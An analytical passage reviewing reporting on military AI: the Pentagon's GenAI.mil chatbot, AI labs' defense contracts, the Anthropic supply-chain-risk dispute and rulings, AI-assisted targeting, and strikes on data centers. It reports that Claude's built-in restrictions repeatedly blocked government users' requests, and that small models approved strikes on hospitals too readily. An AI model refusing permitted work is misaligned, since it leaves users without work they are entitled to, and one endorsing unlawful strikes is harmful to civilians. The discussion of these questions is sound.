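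A March 2026 headline on Fortune's *Anduril* page quotes Luckey urging Silicon Valley to hold that "this is in the hands of the people". If he means that elected governments, not companies, should decide how the military uses technology, that is a reasonable principle. But Anduril is also trying to influence those governments. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that the company issued a 7,000-word document calling for policy changes, including in how the Pentagon buys technology. Such lobbying is ordinary, but legislators who hear from Anduril that its weapons are ready should ask how many test flights there were as well as how many crashes.

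## AI labs as suppliers to the Pentagon

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil in a video on X in December 2025. Gault covered it the same day in 404 Media's *Pete Hegseth Says the Pentagon's New Chatbot Will Make America 'More Lethal'*. He describes the site as a custom chatbot interface for Google's Gemini that can handle some sensitive data but nothing classified. Hegseth called the website "the future of American warfare" and said the technology would make the force "more lethal than ever before". Gault contrasts these promises with the tasks Hegseth named, which he describes as "office work, basically": research, formatting documents, and analyzing video and images.

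### Lethality and office work

Hegseth's language was exaggerated. The website can't hold classified data, so it is poorly suited to planning strikes, and Gault quotes nothing from the video to explain how faster paperwork would make soldiers deadlier.

But armies depend on office work to order shells, book trucks and schedule repairs, and a misfiled form can keep a fighter jet in its hangar for a week. When the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT joined the site, the Pentagon said it supports planning, policy, logistics and administration, Vincent reported. Analyzing video can also be much closer to combat than Gault's phrase suggests, as it was in Project Maven.

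The Pentagon intended GenAI.mil for more than three million people. If each of them saved one hour a week, the total would equal the work of 75,000 people on 40-hour weeks. That would be a large gain, but it would make the force more lethal only if staff spent the hours on something like maintenance or training, rather than on correcting the chatbot's mistakes.

Officials who used GenAI.mil gave mixed accounts in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). One had told staff to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil couldn't yet build agents or work inside an email inbox. These are anecdotes, and the second compares Claude at home with government systems rather than GenAI.mil with no AI. Still,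 they fit Gault's description of GenAI.mil as an office tool better than they fit Hegseth's description.

The Pentagon uses the labs' models for paperwork, and it also runs commercial models on classified networks, including in Maven.

### How the labs came to the Pentagon

Anthropic agreed in November 2024 to supply Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies through Palantir. The next month OpenAI and Anduril announced a partnership to improve defenses against drones. In both cases, the lab worked through an established military supplier.

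In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts directly with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the company behind Grok. Each was worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The labs agreed to build prototypes for uses that ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The documents support her point about close collaboration, but many are heavily redacted, and a contract for a prototype can't show what a model later did in a particular strike.

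Google, which had left Project Maven in 2018, was the first lab on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026. It had planned to add Claude too, until it fell out with Anthropic.

The launch of GenAI.mil is the only one of these steps that Gault certainly covered. His other work on the labs includes a story, listed in 404 Media's index, about an Anthropic executive who forced a chatbot on a gay Discord community.

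### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a court opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. It refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and on March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

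The Pentagon argued that defense software must be available for all lawful purposes. There is a good democratic argument for this, since voters can remove a government but not a software company. There is also a practical one, because a supplier with a veto might use it during an operation. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas operation already under way.

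Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent and other reporters that the department had made a mistake by relying on a single model. Avoiding that mistake is a good reason to buy several models, but not to ban one of them.

Anthropic's position is also sensible. Models make mistakes, and a fully autonomous weapon removes the person who might catch them. "Lawful" can cover more than the public expects. For example, US agencies already buy data about Americans from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model could search that data far faster than any team of analysts. A company can ordinarily decline to sell a product for a use it objects to, as long as the customer can go elsewhere.

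The courts have mostly had to decide what the Pentagon could do after Anthropic refused. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company, calling its designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the Pentagon could still stop buying Claude after the ruling, but it could not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with the company.

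On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. This case concerned a different law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchasing, so the decision did not overturn Lin's. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract term, not because Anthropic favors more regulation of AI.

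Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon's systems. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that if the decision stands, US companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive since 2018.

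Even a victory might not bring Claude back. Michael said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that Maven had switched months earlier. He also said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

### Three limits and a list of targets

The dispute involved three kinds of limit: the lab's usage rules, a contract that allows all lawful purposes, and the law of war. To see how they differ, suppose an officer gives a model files on fifty sites and asks it to rank them as targets. A person will approve each target before any attack. The model's top-ranked site is described as a headquarters in a four-year-old file, but it is now a school.

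Anthropic's written rules would allow the request. They prohibit autonomous warfare, and here a person makes the decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to develop the law of war, likewise does not consider software that advises on targets an autonomous weapon when a human decides.

A lab can also train a model to refuse certain requests, whatever the contract permits. In this case there are no grounds for refusal, because the file appears to describe a headquarters. If the file did mention a school, a refusal might save lives, so it matters how often the Pentagon is willing to let a model refuse.

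*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one of the released documents contained a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected the wording and that the final contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation. The Pentagon evidently wanted the clause, but it is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted it.

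The request may have had a legitimate purpose, since a model that won't summarize a medical report because it describes wounds is useless to an army doctor. But training a model to refuse less may also make it less likely to object to a strike on a hospital, and the small models that Li and colleagues tested already approved such strikes too readily.

A contract allowing all lawful uses would also permit the ranking. It would add no checks beyond those in law, and the Pentagon would initially judge what is lawful. If the lab's engineers thought the officers were approving targets too quickly, they would have no grounds to object under the contract unless the practice was illegal.

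The law of war governs the attack whether a person or a machine drew up the target list. According to the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision*, armed forces must take constant care to limit harm to civilians and must try to verify that each target is a military objective. A military objective must make "an effective contribution to military action", and destroying it must offer "a definite military advantage". An ordinary school meets neither condition, so the law of war is the only one of the three limits that forbids this attack. But it will prevent the attack only if somebody checks the old file. It sets no minimum review time or maximum error rate, and investigators usually arrive after the strike.

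Anthropic's terms would prohibit the software from sending its first choice straight to a drone without human approval. A contract for all lawful purposes would permit this whenever the attack itself was lawful, because no treaty bans autonomous weapons as such. Anthropic and the Pentagon therefore had a real disagreement, but Anthropic's terms would not have protected the school in the first version.

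### The Red Cross on speed

Gault asked whether the law is adequate in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026), published in October 2026. He interviewed Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities. The interview makes the article stronger reporting than his 2023 article on Palantir, which quoted no outside expert.

Gisel's main worry is that software produces targets faster and armies attack them sooner, which leaves less room for human control. He said people tend to trust such systems, and trust them more when they are tired, stressed or rushed, as soldiers often are. He added that some developers work far from any battlefield and may not realize how different the conditions are.

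The arithmetic supports his claim if the number of reviewers stays the same. Suppose a team reviews 20 targets a day, spending 20 minutes on each, and 5% of the targets it approves are wrong. If software raises the number of targets to 200 a day, the team has two minutes for each. It would approve ten times as many wrong targets even if the error rate stayed the same, and the rate would probably rise with so little time for each review.

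Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now scientist, says in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that targeting systems link several algorithms, and each one's flaws feed into the next. If three steps are each right 95% of the time, and no step corrects another's errors, all three will be right only about 86% of the time.

Jacobin's *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Making War More Horrific* (2026) quotes Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, who defends the military's use of AI by saying it sifts data in seconds so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He insists that humans make the final decisions. In principle he could be right that AI helps, because a team that spends less time sorting data has more time to check each target, but whether it does so depends on how many targets its commander wants.

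Gault's evidence doesn't fully support his headline. Gisel told him that AI is "amplifying the destruction", but showing that it has increased the total harm would require comparing the wars in Gaza and Ukraine with similar fighting without AI. Gault's examples from those wars show that armies use AI to choose targets, but not how many people would have died without it.

Two of the examples also need qualification. Gault writes that the Israel Defense Forces told journalists it did not thoroughly vet the lists from Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as targets, but the +972 Magazine investigation he links to relied on unnamed intelligence officers, whose account the army disputed. He also writes that Russian drones with AI are "deciding which humans to kill". Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that, according to experts, nobody had confirmed the use of a fully autonomous weapon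 directly against people. The difference may be in what counts as confirmation or as full autonomy, but Gault presents the matter as settled.

Gisel told Gault that the law of war already applies to every weapon, "those of yesterday, those of today, and those of tomorrow", but he also wants new rules that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. One of his red lines is any AI support system that removes humans from the decision to kill. Governments are moving slowly. Gault reports that Russian and American diplomats stripped a proposed UN treaty of its power in September, and that the UN announced another initiative on October 20.

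### Data centers as targets

Military AI often runs in commercial data centers that also hold other customers' data. *Data Centers Are War Targets Now* (Gault, 2026) reported on October 15 that Ukrainian drones had struck Russian data centers four times in a week. Three strikes hit Yandex, which runs much of Russia's everyday internet, and the fourth hit a center operated by Sberbank, the country's largest bank. Russians lost access to email, and taxi and bus apps worked only intermittently. Gault also corrected an online rumor that the strikes had shut down Russian bot farms.

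Klaudia Klonowska, who studies new technology and international law, told Gault that data centers are lawful targets only in "very limited situations", when a military uses them. Attackers struggle to find out whether a military uses a particular center, and many centers hold civilian and military data together. Under the law of war, military use can make such a center a military objective, but the attacker must still weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about how much weight to give the loss of a service such as email.

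Governments have offered justifications that outsiders can't easily check. Russian state media said a Ukrainian data center that Russia hit in September held Palantir's data, which Ukraine denied. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy called Ukraine's own strikes a "symmetrical response", but the legal test depends on what each building does, not on symmetry. When Iran struck Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March, its state television said the centers supported enemy military and intelligence work, according to The Intercept (2026).

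A legal analysis in Just Security gives reasons to doubt Iran's claim. The US military would need special authorization to move its data to those centers, and the analysis found no evidence that it had or hadn't done so. Armies also often keep the computing for urgent operations close to the fighting, because sending data to a distant center takes time.

*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) identifies four major legal questions in the Russian and Ukrainian attacks alone. The practical problem for the labs and the cloud companies that host them is that if a commercial data center runs the model that ranks an army's targets, the enemy can seriously argue that the building contributes to military action. An attack could also harm hospitals and shops that store their records there but had no say in the military contract.
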